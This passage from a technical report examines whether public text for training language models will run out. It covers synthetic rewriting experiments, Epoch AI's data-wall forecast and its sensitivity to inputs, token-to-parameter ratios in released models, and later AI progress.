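where N and D describe the new model as before, M is the size of the rewriter and R is now the share of training tokens that are rewrites. If the two models are the same size, a rewritten token costs two thirds more than a natural one. If a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters supplies a model with 22 billion, the surcharge is about 5 per cent.

Roberts's team estimated from small runs that, when natural text is plentiful, the best share of rewrites in the training data rises from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 per cent at 10²². They then trained four models with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget. The model with 32 per cent rewrites had the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for natural text alone. It also outperformed its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the training computation, so a model trained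 on rewrites can surpass the model that produced them.

The gain varied widely across types of text. About a third of the average gain came from computer code, which the rewriter's training text covered much better than the natural text did. On two collections of ordinary web pages, the rewrites slightly increased the loss.

Their other experiment comes closer to a frontier developer's situation because it uses almost no outside knowledge. The team trained a rewriter on a single pass over a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens, giving it as many parameters as the model that would train on its rewrites. They then taught it to follow instructions using only 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model. Mixing the rewrites with the original text gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone, at every model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest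 model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent at a training budget equivalent to three epochs to 71 per cent at 24 epochs.

This is the best evidence that rewriting can help without new facts, though it did not help in every case. On question-answering tests, the largest model did better without rewrites until the budget exceeded six epochs. Roberts's team did not count the compute used to train the rewriter, which equals one epoch. Counting it would add a third to the smallest budget but only 4 per cent to the largest.

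*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) also trains its synthesiser on the training text, to model how related documents connect. In training runs of a trillion tokens, the best synthetic share was about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), about 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. The larger model's best result came at the highest share tested, so its optimum could be higher.

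| Study | Model size | Measure | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, rephrased text | 200 million to 1 billion | Loss | about 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | up to 22 billion | Loss, with rewriting costs | under 10%, rising to 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues, 5 billion tokens | 3 billion | Loss, with rewriting costs | 13%, rising to 71% |
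| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion and 6 billion | Benchmarks and perplexity | 12.5% and 25% |

A fixed percentage of synthetic data would be another unreliable rule of thumb, because the best share depends on the test, the shortage of natural text and the budget.

### How much a synthetic token is worth

Kim's 2026 experiments allow a rough estimate of how many fresh tokens synthetic data can replace. The team reused the setting of their earlier work on unlimited computing, with 200 million tokens of web text, and tuned a model of 300 million parameters. Repetition and regularisation alone gave a loss of 3.55. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, then rewrote each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times. The loss fell to 3.41 and levelled off, which the team equate to having 1.48 times as much real text.

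The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, which had the same effect as 96 million fresh ones. On average, each synthetic token was worth about one fortieth of a fresh one. The early rewrites must have helped more than the late ones, because the gains had stopped by the end.

Arranging the same material differently raised its value. When the team joined a page and all its rewrites into one long document, a "megadoc", the result was worth 1.64 times the real text. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first, perhaps because reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions is a harder and more useful exercise than summarising it. Another kind of megadoc, with model-written explanations inserted between the parts of a page, was worth 1.80 times the real text. Those explanations were shorter, so each token was worth about one fourteenth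 of a fresh one.

Averaging many models trained partly on rewrites also lowered the loss by at least 0.12 beyond what an ensemble could reach on real text alone. Text that a model generated without a source page improved single models but did not lower the loss that a large ensemble could reach. Basing synthetic text on real documents therefore seems to provide a benefit that free generation does not.

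*BeyondWeb* implies a very different ratio. If 23.2 billion mixed tokens match 180 billion web tokens, each synthetic token replaced about 18 web tokens. Kim's figure is based on how well a model predicts more text from the same source, while the company's is based on how well a model answers test questions, and it compares the company's product with lightly filtered web text. There may also be no fixed ratio between synthetic and fresh tokens, because in Roberts's formula rewriting changes the loss that would remain with unlimited training.

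Estimates of where the gains from synthetic data end also rest on long extrapolations. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate that returns from synthetic mathematics diminish at about 300 billion tokens, but their largest runs used 4.5 billion. A different team, Qin and colleagues, found that paraphrases, like repeated text, lose value as models grow. Roberts and colleagues report that this team projects no benefit from paraphrasing beyond 7 billion parameters, and offer their own 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample. The counterexample is only partial, because that model had plenty of natural text and its rewriter supplied outside knowledge of code.

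Developers already generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes, but none of these experiments measures what a synthetic token is worth to a frontier model. Kang's team call for tests above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Such tests would be expensive, and the differences would be small. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, going from 20 trillion to 80 trillion fresh tokens lowered the loss by only about 0.011. If the additional 60 trillion tokens were synthetic and worth half as much, the loss would fall by 0.008. To tell these two cases apart, a developer would have to train two frontier-sized models that differ only in the source of the extra tokens, and detect a difference in loss of 0.003.

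## Trend extrapolation: how the data-wall forecast is calculated

The best-known estimate of when text will run out comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected how much public human text exists and how much the largest training runs will use, then calculated the year when the two amounts would meet. They first estimated that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Their 2024 revision gave a median of 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

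### How much text there is

The estimate starts with the size of Google's search index. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of web pages, and checked how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The team estimated that these pages contain 510 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 2,000 tokens a page.

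Developers discard most web text because its quality is too low for training. The team assumed that 10 to 40 per cent is usable. That range is plausible. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published later in 2024, reports that the makers of FineWeb, a public dataset, discarded about 85 per cent of their tokens.

The last step adjusts for training on the same text more than once. Based on Muennighoff's experiments, Villalobos's team assumed that this repetition is equivalent to having two to five times as much text. The low assumptions give 510 × 0.1 × 2, or about 100 trillion tokens, and the high ones give 510 × 0.4 × 5, or about 1,000 trillion. The geometric mean of the two is a little over 300 trillion. These results match Epoch AI's published "effective stock" of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

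At the midpoint, only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are unique. The rest are repeat readings, so the 300 trillion is not a count of tokens on the web.

### How fast developers use it

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One was to extend the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At that growth rate, training sets would go from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years, by September 2027.

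The other projection starts from computing power, and it is the only place where a ratio of data to parameters enters the forecast. Training takes C = 6 × N × D operations. If developers always choose 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from Hoffmann's sweep, then N = D/20. Substituting this gives C = 6 × D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20/6 × C)

Epoch AI expected the largest training run to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028. Multiplying by 20/6 gives 1.67 × 10²⁹, and the square root is 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or about 400 trillion tokens for a model of 20 trillion parameters. That is close to the estimated stock. If the stock were exactly 300 trillion tokens, demand would reach it about four months earlier.

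The forecast's assumption about computation has held up so far. According to Epoch AI's current figures, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would take just under three years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, or until around the middle of 2028.

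### What changed after 2022

The 2022 version used a much smaller stock. Villalobos's team looked at the collections that developers then trained on, which were about half web text filtered by users or editors, with the rest books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated that digitised books contain 0.6 trillion to 1.8 trillion words, papers 0.6 trillion to 1 trillion, and public code 0.3 trillion to 4.2 trillion. Assuming that these sources would supply 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set, they arrived at about 9 trillion words in total, or roughly 10 trillion tokens. The largest data set at the time held 2 trillion words, and data sets were doubling in size every 16 months.

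Two findings from 2023 raised that stock estimate. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections did, and because web pages are far more plentiful, this raised the estimate about fivefold. The repetition experiments raised it another two to five times. Together with a larger count of the web, these findings made the estimated stock about 30 times as big. At 2.4-fold growth a year, using up a stock 30 times as big takes another 3.9 years, which is about the gap between the two forecasts. The web itself hardly changed in those two years, but the team revised its view of which text is usable and how many times a model can usefully train on it.

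Others still use a figure close to the older one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and describes models as already approaching that limit. Llama 3 was trained on more than that two years earlier, so 10 trillion cannot be the most that developers are willing to train on. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described data needs as growing tenfold every three years, or about 2.2-fold a year, and judged that there was probably enough text until 2030, with great uncertainty after that.

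Epoch AI's most recent report on the question is *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned. It keeps the estimated stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and raises the growth rate of training datasets to 2.7-fold a year. It gives no new median year, but concludes that frontier runs could use all of this text before 2030, especially if developers train small models for a long time.

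### Which inputs matter

Because demand grows exponentially, a large error in any input moves the date only modestly. If the stock or the projected use is wrong by a factor of k, the date shifts by ln(k)/ln(2.4) years. Doubling the stock delays the date by 0.69/0.88, or about 0.8 years. The table applies this formula to several inputs.

| Change to the forecast | Effect | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
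| 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | Use falls by 29% | 5 months later |
| 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | Use rises 2.2-fold | 11 months earlier |
| Half the computation goes to reinforcement learning | Use falls by 29% | 5 months later |
| Repeats worth half a fresh token, over five epochs | Stock multiplied by 3, not 5 | 7 months earlier |
| 10% of web text usable instead of 40% | Stock falls by three quarters | 19 months earlier |
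| Stock ten times smaller | Stock falls by 90% | 2 years 8 months earlier |

The ratio of 20 is one of the least important numbers in the forecast. For a fixed computing budget, the text needed grows with the square root of the ratio, so a developer who doubles the tokens per parameter needs only 41 per cent more text, because the model shrinks at the same time. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range of 4 to 40 for very large budgets. A ratio of 4 would delay the date by 11 months, and a ratio of 40 would bring it forward by 5 months. Mixtures of experts, with perhaps 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, would bring it forward by 8 to 12 months. The combined forecast moves less than these figures suggest, because it also includes the extrapolated historical trend, which does not use the ratio.

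Epoch AI's variations on its forecast agree with this arithmetic. Villalobos's team built a simple model of a developer who divides a computing budget between training and serving users, where demand rises with quality and falls with price. If customers are sensitive to price, the most profitable model is smaller than the compute-optimal one and trains on more text. The developer uses about five times the usual ratio, or 100 tokens per parameter, under one set of assumptions and 100 times the usual ratio under another. The stock of text runs out by 2027 in the first case and by 2025 in the second, while the logarithm formula gives shifts of 11 months and 2 years 8 months. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version had 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the usual ratio, so at least one major developer was already overtraining heavily.

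The growth rate deserves more attention. Starting again from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and aiming for 300 trillion:

- at 2-fold growth a year, which is what a fixed ratio implies if computation grows fourfold, the stock lasts until August 2028
- at 2.7-fold, the rate in *AI in 2030*, it lasts until spring 2027
- at 3.7-fold, the rate on a data page from Epoch AI, it lasts until August 2026.

The forecast date therefore varies by two years depending on which of one organisation's published growth rates is used. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI assumed fourfold growth in computation, counted the whole indexed web without a quality filter, and put the "data wall" for text in 2029, then about five years away.

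The assumption that the ratio stays constant as budgets grow matters more to the forecast than the value 20. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, fivefold growth in computation a year means 2.2-fold growth in text, and Llama 3's successors reach 300 trillion tokens at the start of 2028. Under the 2020 advice from Kaplan's team, tokens would grow only as the budget to the power 0.27, or about 1.5-fold a year, and the date would slip to 2031. That advice is inefficient when text is plentiful, but a developer who is running out of text can deliberately let the ratio fall, with the modest loss of efficiency described earlier. The forecast therefore describes how much text developers would use if it stayed as easy to get as it was in 2024.

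### From a used-up stock to a stall

Once the largest training run uses the whole stock of text, the developer can still make the model bigger. Villalobos's team used Besiroglu's version of the scaling law to test how much this helps. They held the text at 300 trillion tokens, treated every token as new, and used all additional compute to add parameters.

With D fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the extra loss from limited training text stays at 0.0106, and only the extra loss from limited parameters can shrink. The floor in the table, 1.817, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The table starts from a model with 15 trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to train. The last column shows how much computation would reach the same loss if text were unlimited and the model still had 20 tokens per parameter.

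| Computation | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the floor | Equivalent with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 trillion | 20 | 0.0232 | 1× |
| 10× | 150 trillion | 2 | 0.0162 | 7× |
| 100× | 1,500 trillion | 0.2 | 0.0131 | 25× |
| 1,000× | 15,000 trillion | 0.02 | 0.0117 | 46× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.0106 | about 80× |

The text shortage barely reduces the benefit of the first tenfold increase in computation. The next tenfold increase is equivalent to only about a 3.5-fold increase without the shortage, and the one after that to less than a 2-fold increase. This agrees with the conclusion of Villalobos and colleagues that enlarging the model on fixed text can deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but takes two to three orders of magnitude more computation. They estimated that this would sustain progress at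 a declining rate for another three to six years before a final plateau. By this estimate, a developer who exhausts the text in 2028 would slow down gradually into the early 2030s.

The calculation applies the scaling law far beyond the runs it was fitted to. Even before the model is enlarged, the starting point in the table has about 900 times as many parameters and 600 times as many tokens as the largest of Hoffmann's runs. The standard error on the floor is 0.03, which is more than the 0.023 by which loss can still fall under the formula. Small changes in the constants therefore change the answer a great deal. With Hoffmann's original constants, which fit the runs less well, the shortage has a much larger effect. The text term is 0.031 instead of 0.0106, and enlarging the model without limit is worth about 12 times the computation instead of 80.

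The lower rows also fall in a range where the law is known to fail. The five runs that Besiroglu's team left out of their fit had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them, for reasons nobody has explained, had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs with similar budgets. A developer in the table's position falls below 0.4 tokens per parameter after about a 50-fold increase in computation, so the 100-fold and 1,000-fold rows are probably too optimistic for anyone using an ordinary training recipe.

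Counting repeats as fresh text is also a problem, because about two thirds of the 300 trillion tokens are repeats. By Chai and Xiong's formula for the repetition penalty, training a model with 15 trillion parameters on 100 trillion unique tokens three times adds about 0.016 to its loss. For a model ten times as large, the penalty is about 0.18, while the extra size lowers the loss by only 0.007. These numbers are rough at best, because the formula comes from far smaller models and stronger weight decay would shrink the penalty. A developer could also avoid the penalty by training on the text only once. But repeating text and enlarging the model each reduce the benefit of the other, and the forecast followed by the fixed-text calculation gives full credit for both.

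On the other hand, the scaling law holds the training recipe constant, and recipes improve. For a run the size of Grok 4, the formula leaves about 0.05 of removable loss on web text. OpenAI's held-out loss on code has recently been falling by about three times that much per year. Code and web text are not directly comparable, but a fall that fast probably owes more to better methods and data than to size. Villalobos's team cite an estimate that better algorithms and training techniques cut the computation needed for a given performance by about 2.5-fold a year, with a wide margin of error. They do not know how much of this gain comes from using less text, but they think it could make up for the exhausted stock if the share is large.

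### Epoch AI's conclusion

Villalobos and colleagues expect that training on public human text alone will not be able to continue a decade on, but they do not forecast a stall, because they think developers will probably have adopted other sources before then. *Will we run out of ML data?*, their 2022 summary, gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040, even though their median date for running out of high-quality text was less than two years away. The 20 per cent figure is the geometric mean of estimates from colleagues they polled, so it is an opinion rather than an output of the model.

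Their optimism is based on several possible substitutes, some much stronger than others. Private text is the weakest. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using private messages would gravely violate users' privacy, and the text is split among competing companies. The team estimate that even a developer who could use all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

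Images and video would add more tokens, but it is unclear how much they would help with language. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, that is roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the text. With wider assumptions about tokens per image, quality and repetition, the combined stock of all media runs from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The range is wide partly because the conversion from images to text tokens is very uncertain. One current model uses 1,024 tokens for an image and a more compact encoder uses 32, but these counts don't measure how much an image teaches a model about subjects such as history or law.

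Synthetic text could in principle remove the limit, but generating it takes extra computation. Epoch AI considers a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the computation of its predecessor, using text the predecessor generates. If the predecessor reasons step by step, each answer takes about ten times as much computation, and its quality rises to roughly that of a model trained with ten times the computation. Generating the data then takes about as much computation as training on it, so the total doubles. If computation grows fourfold a year, that doubling amounts to a six-month delay. Epoch AI called this very speculative because nobody had used the technique at that scale to pretrain a frontier model.

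In 2024 the leading companies spent far less on data than on chips, and they would have a strong incentive to reverse this if data became the scarcer input. Epoch AI writes of the resulting research that "we expect such efforts to succeed". This is a judgement about incentives, and Epoch AI describes its case for alternative data sources as mostly qualitative.

### The case that the shortage will bind

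Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of both the forecast and the refitted scaling law, emphasized the limits of scaling. He told O'Brien (2024) of the Associated Press that there was "a serious bottleneck", because developers without enough data can no longer scale up their models efficiently. This is compatible with the paper's conclusion, since scaling can continue after the text runs out but require far more resources for each improvement, as the table above shows.

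A stronger version of the case rests on the limits of checked synthetic data, which can relieve a shortage of mathematics or code but not one of history or medicine. Epoch AI concedes that copyright could make this worse, since it is most likely to restrict books and reputable news, which are among the best sources for such subjects. On this view, when the total stock runs out matters less than when the good text in a particular field runs out, which may be much earlier.

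Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds an argument about quality. Much of the recent progress from data has come from collecting the best of what people already know, by filtering web pages, hiring experts to write demonstrations and building exercises out of real software. Once training data matches the work of the best human experts, developers have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought holds that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs and slowed progress in 2025, although reinforcement learning made up the difference.

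Forethought does not measure that loss, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since no one can observe how 2025 would have gone with more text available. It also concludes that the shortage slows progress without stopping it. Better training methods get the same capability from less data, and reinforcement learning can already produce examples beyond human quality where answers can be checked. Forethought concedes that the effect of reaching the human ceiling may be small, because data quality in many fields has been approaching that ceiling for some time without an obvious slowdown.

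## Observation: what released models used and what happened after the warnings

Developers short of text would have to train on fewer tokens per parameter, or else repeat text or add synthetic text. Many companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish enough figures to check whether they have done either.

### Tokens per parameter in released models

The counts below come from the developers' technical reports and model cards. For mixture-of-experts models, the number in brackets is the active parameter count.

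| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Disclosed repeats or synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 | about a fifth repeats |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | some repeats |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 | – |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 | – |
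| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 37 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 109 billion (17 billion) | 40 trillion | 367 | 2,350 | tokens include images |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 400 billion (17 billion) | 22 trillion | 55 | 1,290 | tokens include images |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,640 | trillions of synthetic tokens |
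| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 | some rewritten text |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 355 billion (32 billion) | 23 trillion | 65 | 720 | best web pages repeated |
| Trinity Large (January 2026) | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,310 | over 8 trillion synthetic tokens |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 | – |
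| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 32 trillion | 20 | 650 | – |

A dash means the developer gives no figure, not that the model made a single pass over its training data. Alibaba gives 36 trillion tokens for the whole Qwen3 family, and the table's entry for the 235-billion-parameter model is based on the assumption that it was trained on all of them.

The number of training tokens per total parameter varies about a thousandfold across these models, and most of that range comes from Meta training three sizes of Llama 3 on the same text. Meta could have trained the 8-billion-parameter model on far less text, but more training text can improve a small model without making it more expensive to run.

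The same motive probably explains the mixtures of experts. According to the published scaling curves, the best ratio for such models is very roughly 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, and all nine exceed that range at least threefold. Developers who lacked text would instead have used their computing power to train more parameters. These developers may have lacked money or chips, but they do not seem to have been short of text.

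The last column partly supports the opposite view, at least for good text. GLM-4.5's training repeated its highest-rated web pages more than three times, although lower-rated pages were abundant. Moonshot AI rewrote knowledge-heavy text for Kimi K2 because one pass was too few for the model to learn it and many identical passes risked overfitting. Nearly half of Trinity Large's tokens are synthetic. If the rest contain no repeats, the model was trained on about 22 natural tokens per parameter, out of 43 in total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that synthetic data are still not replacing real data in pretraining, which is compatible with Trinity Large's use of synthetic text to supplement natural text.

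Companies with leading closed models could be much closer to a data shortage than the table suggests. According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years only because frontier companies stopped reporting them. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) cites speculation that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, about 600 billion of them active. At that size, even if OpenAI had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Scout, it would have had only 4 to 8 tokens per total parameter and about 67 per active parameter.

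### Cook's hundred tokens per parameter

In *From logistic regression to AI*, Cook likened a figure of 100 tokens per parameter to the ten-events rule. That figure is defensible as a middle value, since half the models in the table have fewer than 40 tokens per total parameter and the typical mixture-of-experts model has about 700 per active parameter. But it describes individual models poorly, because none of the fourteen has between 65 and 153 tokens per total parameter.

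Because a token and a patient are different units, Cook also compared the two kinds of model in bits. His clinical example has 200 patients, four yes/no predictors and four parameters. The predictors contain 800 bits of data, and the parameters contain 40 bits if each is meaningful to about three decimal places, or ten bits. The ratio is 20 bits of data per parameter bit, or 200 if every predictor is a ten-bit number. For a language model, he counted 32 bits per token and 8 bits per parameter, which gives a ratio of 400 at 100 tokens per parameter.

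The 32 bits are the space a computer commonly uses to store a token's number, but a token contributes much less information than that. Choosing one token from GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 takes less than 16 bits. Most of those bits are predictable from the preceding text, and only about 3.4 are new by the estimate used earlier for storage capacity. One hundred tokens then contain 340 bits of new information, and the ratio falls from 400 to about 42.

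This correction seems to help Cook, because 42 lies between his two clinical figures. But the 3.4 bits measure what the language model has to predict, while the clinical count measures the inputs the regression predicts from. A fair comparison would count the clinical outcomes instead.

If a fraction p of patients have the outcome, each patient's result carries

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

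bits. At 20 per cent that is 0.72 bits. Ten events per parameter mean 50 patients, so the outcomes supply 36 bits per parameter, about a tenth of the language model's 340. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes and converts the result to tokens.

| Patients with the outcome | Patients per parameter at ten events | Bits of outcome per parameter | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
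| 1% | 1,000 | 81 | 24 |
| 10% | 100 | 47 | 14 |
| 20% | 50 | 36 | 11 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 6 |

On this basis, the ten-events rule corresponds to between 6 and 24 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fall inside that range by their total parameter counts. GPT-3 falls below it, and the other nine models are above it. The smallest Llama 3 is at more than 6,000 bits per parameter.

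The agreement for four models is probably a coincidence. If the clinical rule applied to language models, GPT-3 should have overfitted badly, because it had 6 bits per parameter and the rule requires at least 20. The GPT-3 paper compared the model's loss on training text with its loss on held-out text and found that the gap hardly grew as models became larger or trained for longer. OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to the held-out text being harder. GPT-3's low ratio made it less efficient, as Chinchilla later demonstrated, but did not cause the overfitting that the clinical rule is meant to prevent.

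Coveney and Succi make the opposite mistake when they say that language models work despite having more parameters than data. Every model in the first table has more tokens than parameters.

### Dataset sizes against the forecast

Epoch AI's forecast extended a trend in which the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the largest training set would reach 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. In April 2025, Meta and Alibaba released models trained on 40 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. The largest figure in the table for a model released after that month is 32 trillion, or 37 per cent of the April 2026 projection.

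A faster growth trend had already stopped holding. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that datasets for language models had tripled every year since 2010, with GPT-2 trained on 4 billion tokens in 2019 and GPT-4 on almost 13 trillion in 2023. If datasets had kept tripling each year after GPT-4, they would have reached about 43 trillion tokens by April 2024, nearly three times what Meta used for Llama 3.

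The developers who still publish their figures train with much less compute than the frontier companies, so this slowdown does not show that the data wall arrived early. By the formula C = 6ND, with N counting active parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a quarter of what the largest Llama 3 took two years earlier and about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. Epoch AI's formula predicts a training set of under 6 trillion tokens for that much compute, but DeepSeek used more than five times as many.

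A frontier company probably cannot use its full computing budget at the high token-to-parameter ratios of the open-weight developers unless it repeats text heavily or generates its own. If xAI had trained Grok 4 at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 650 tokens per active parameter, a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have required about 230 trillion tokens, or about 165 trillion if half the computation went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's midpoint estimate of the usable public stock, counting each token once, is only about 100 trillion. The company could still train at 20 tokens per parameter, which would take 41 trillion tokens.

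Nobody outside the companies knows which of these they chose. They began disclosing less just as the answer became interesting, so the published figures are not enough to determine whether the largest runs have used up the available text.

### What happened after the warnings

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached peak data, because there is only one internet, and that pretraining in its current form would end. In January 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that developers had used essentially all human knowledge for training. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose training run is still the largest known.

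Later warnings are not fully independent, and some may repeat the same Epoch AI calculation. *AI Summer, Data Winter*, by Data Stewards, quotes Stanford's AI Index on concerns about a data peak between 2026 and 2032, the same interval as in Epoch AI's forecast. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) also relies on an Epoch AI estimate, alongside a prediction by Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, of a data wall by the end of the decade.

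When the Stanford AI100 panel issued its warning in November 2026, it forecast that methods would change, not that progress would stall. According to the takeaways listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be equally surprising if that pace continues. Sutskever had likewise named reasoning, synthetic data and software agents as possible successors to pretraining.

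AI kept improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the organisation's index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The best score was 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best model solved 2 per cent before o3 appeared, about 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

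*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with results and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most forecasts. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 23 per cent by the same date, but models reached 53 per cent a year early. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

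Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. Predictions were also fairly close on most of the other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters underestimated progress less consistently than Todd's title implies, but progress did not stall on any benchmark in either scorecard.

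This is good evidence against a stall but weak evidence about the supply of training text, because nobody in these exercises was forecasting that supply and models can improve for reasons unrelated to it. Todd lists four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation at run time and better software around the model) and judges that all four kept working, but benchmark scores combine their effects.

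Coveney and Succi's "wall" is a separate claim that more text would not refute. They argue that loss falls so slowly as models grow that reliable scientific use is out of reach. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters or tokens. They see no sign that overfitting has broken the scaling trend over nearly six orders of magnitude, so in their view the obstacle is the expense of scaling.

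Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.05 for computing power. At that rate, cutting the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 that OpenAI reached in 2026 would take about 37 times as much computation. Three years of fivefold growth a year supply 125 times as much. The comparison is loose because the exponent comes from web text and OpenAI's figures come from code, but progress can evidently continue despite steep diminishing returns while computation grows this fast.

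### How much of the progress came from pretraining

Capability gains cannot show whether companies ran out of training text, mainly because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can improve models without more of it. A company that had run out of text could still have produced OpenAI's 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two effects for open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov estimated that scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 per cent as fast among models whose base versions predict text equally well (have the same perplexity) as they did across the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data.

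By this estimate, about 7 of the 14 points that the best score gained between March 2025 and March 2026 would have come from improvements outside pretraining, and the rest from better base models. Ivanov is unsure how well the estimate transfers to closed models, and the interval for gains outside pretraining runs from 5 to 10 points. If the estimate is roughly right, a complete halt in pretraining would have slowed progress by about half. The other half might not have continued unchanged, since nobody has yet had to rely on reinforcement learning alone for long.

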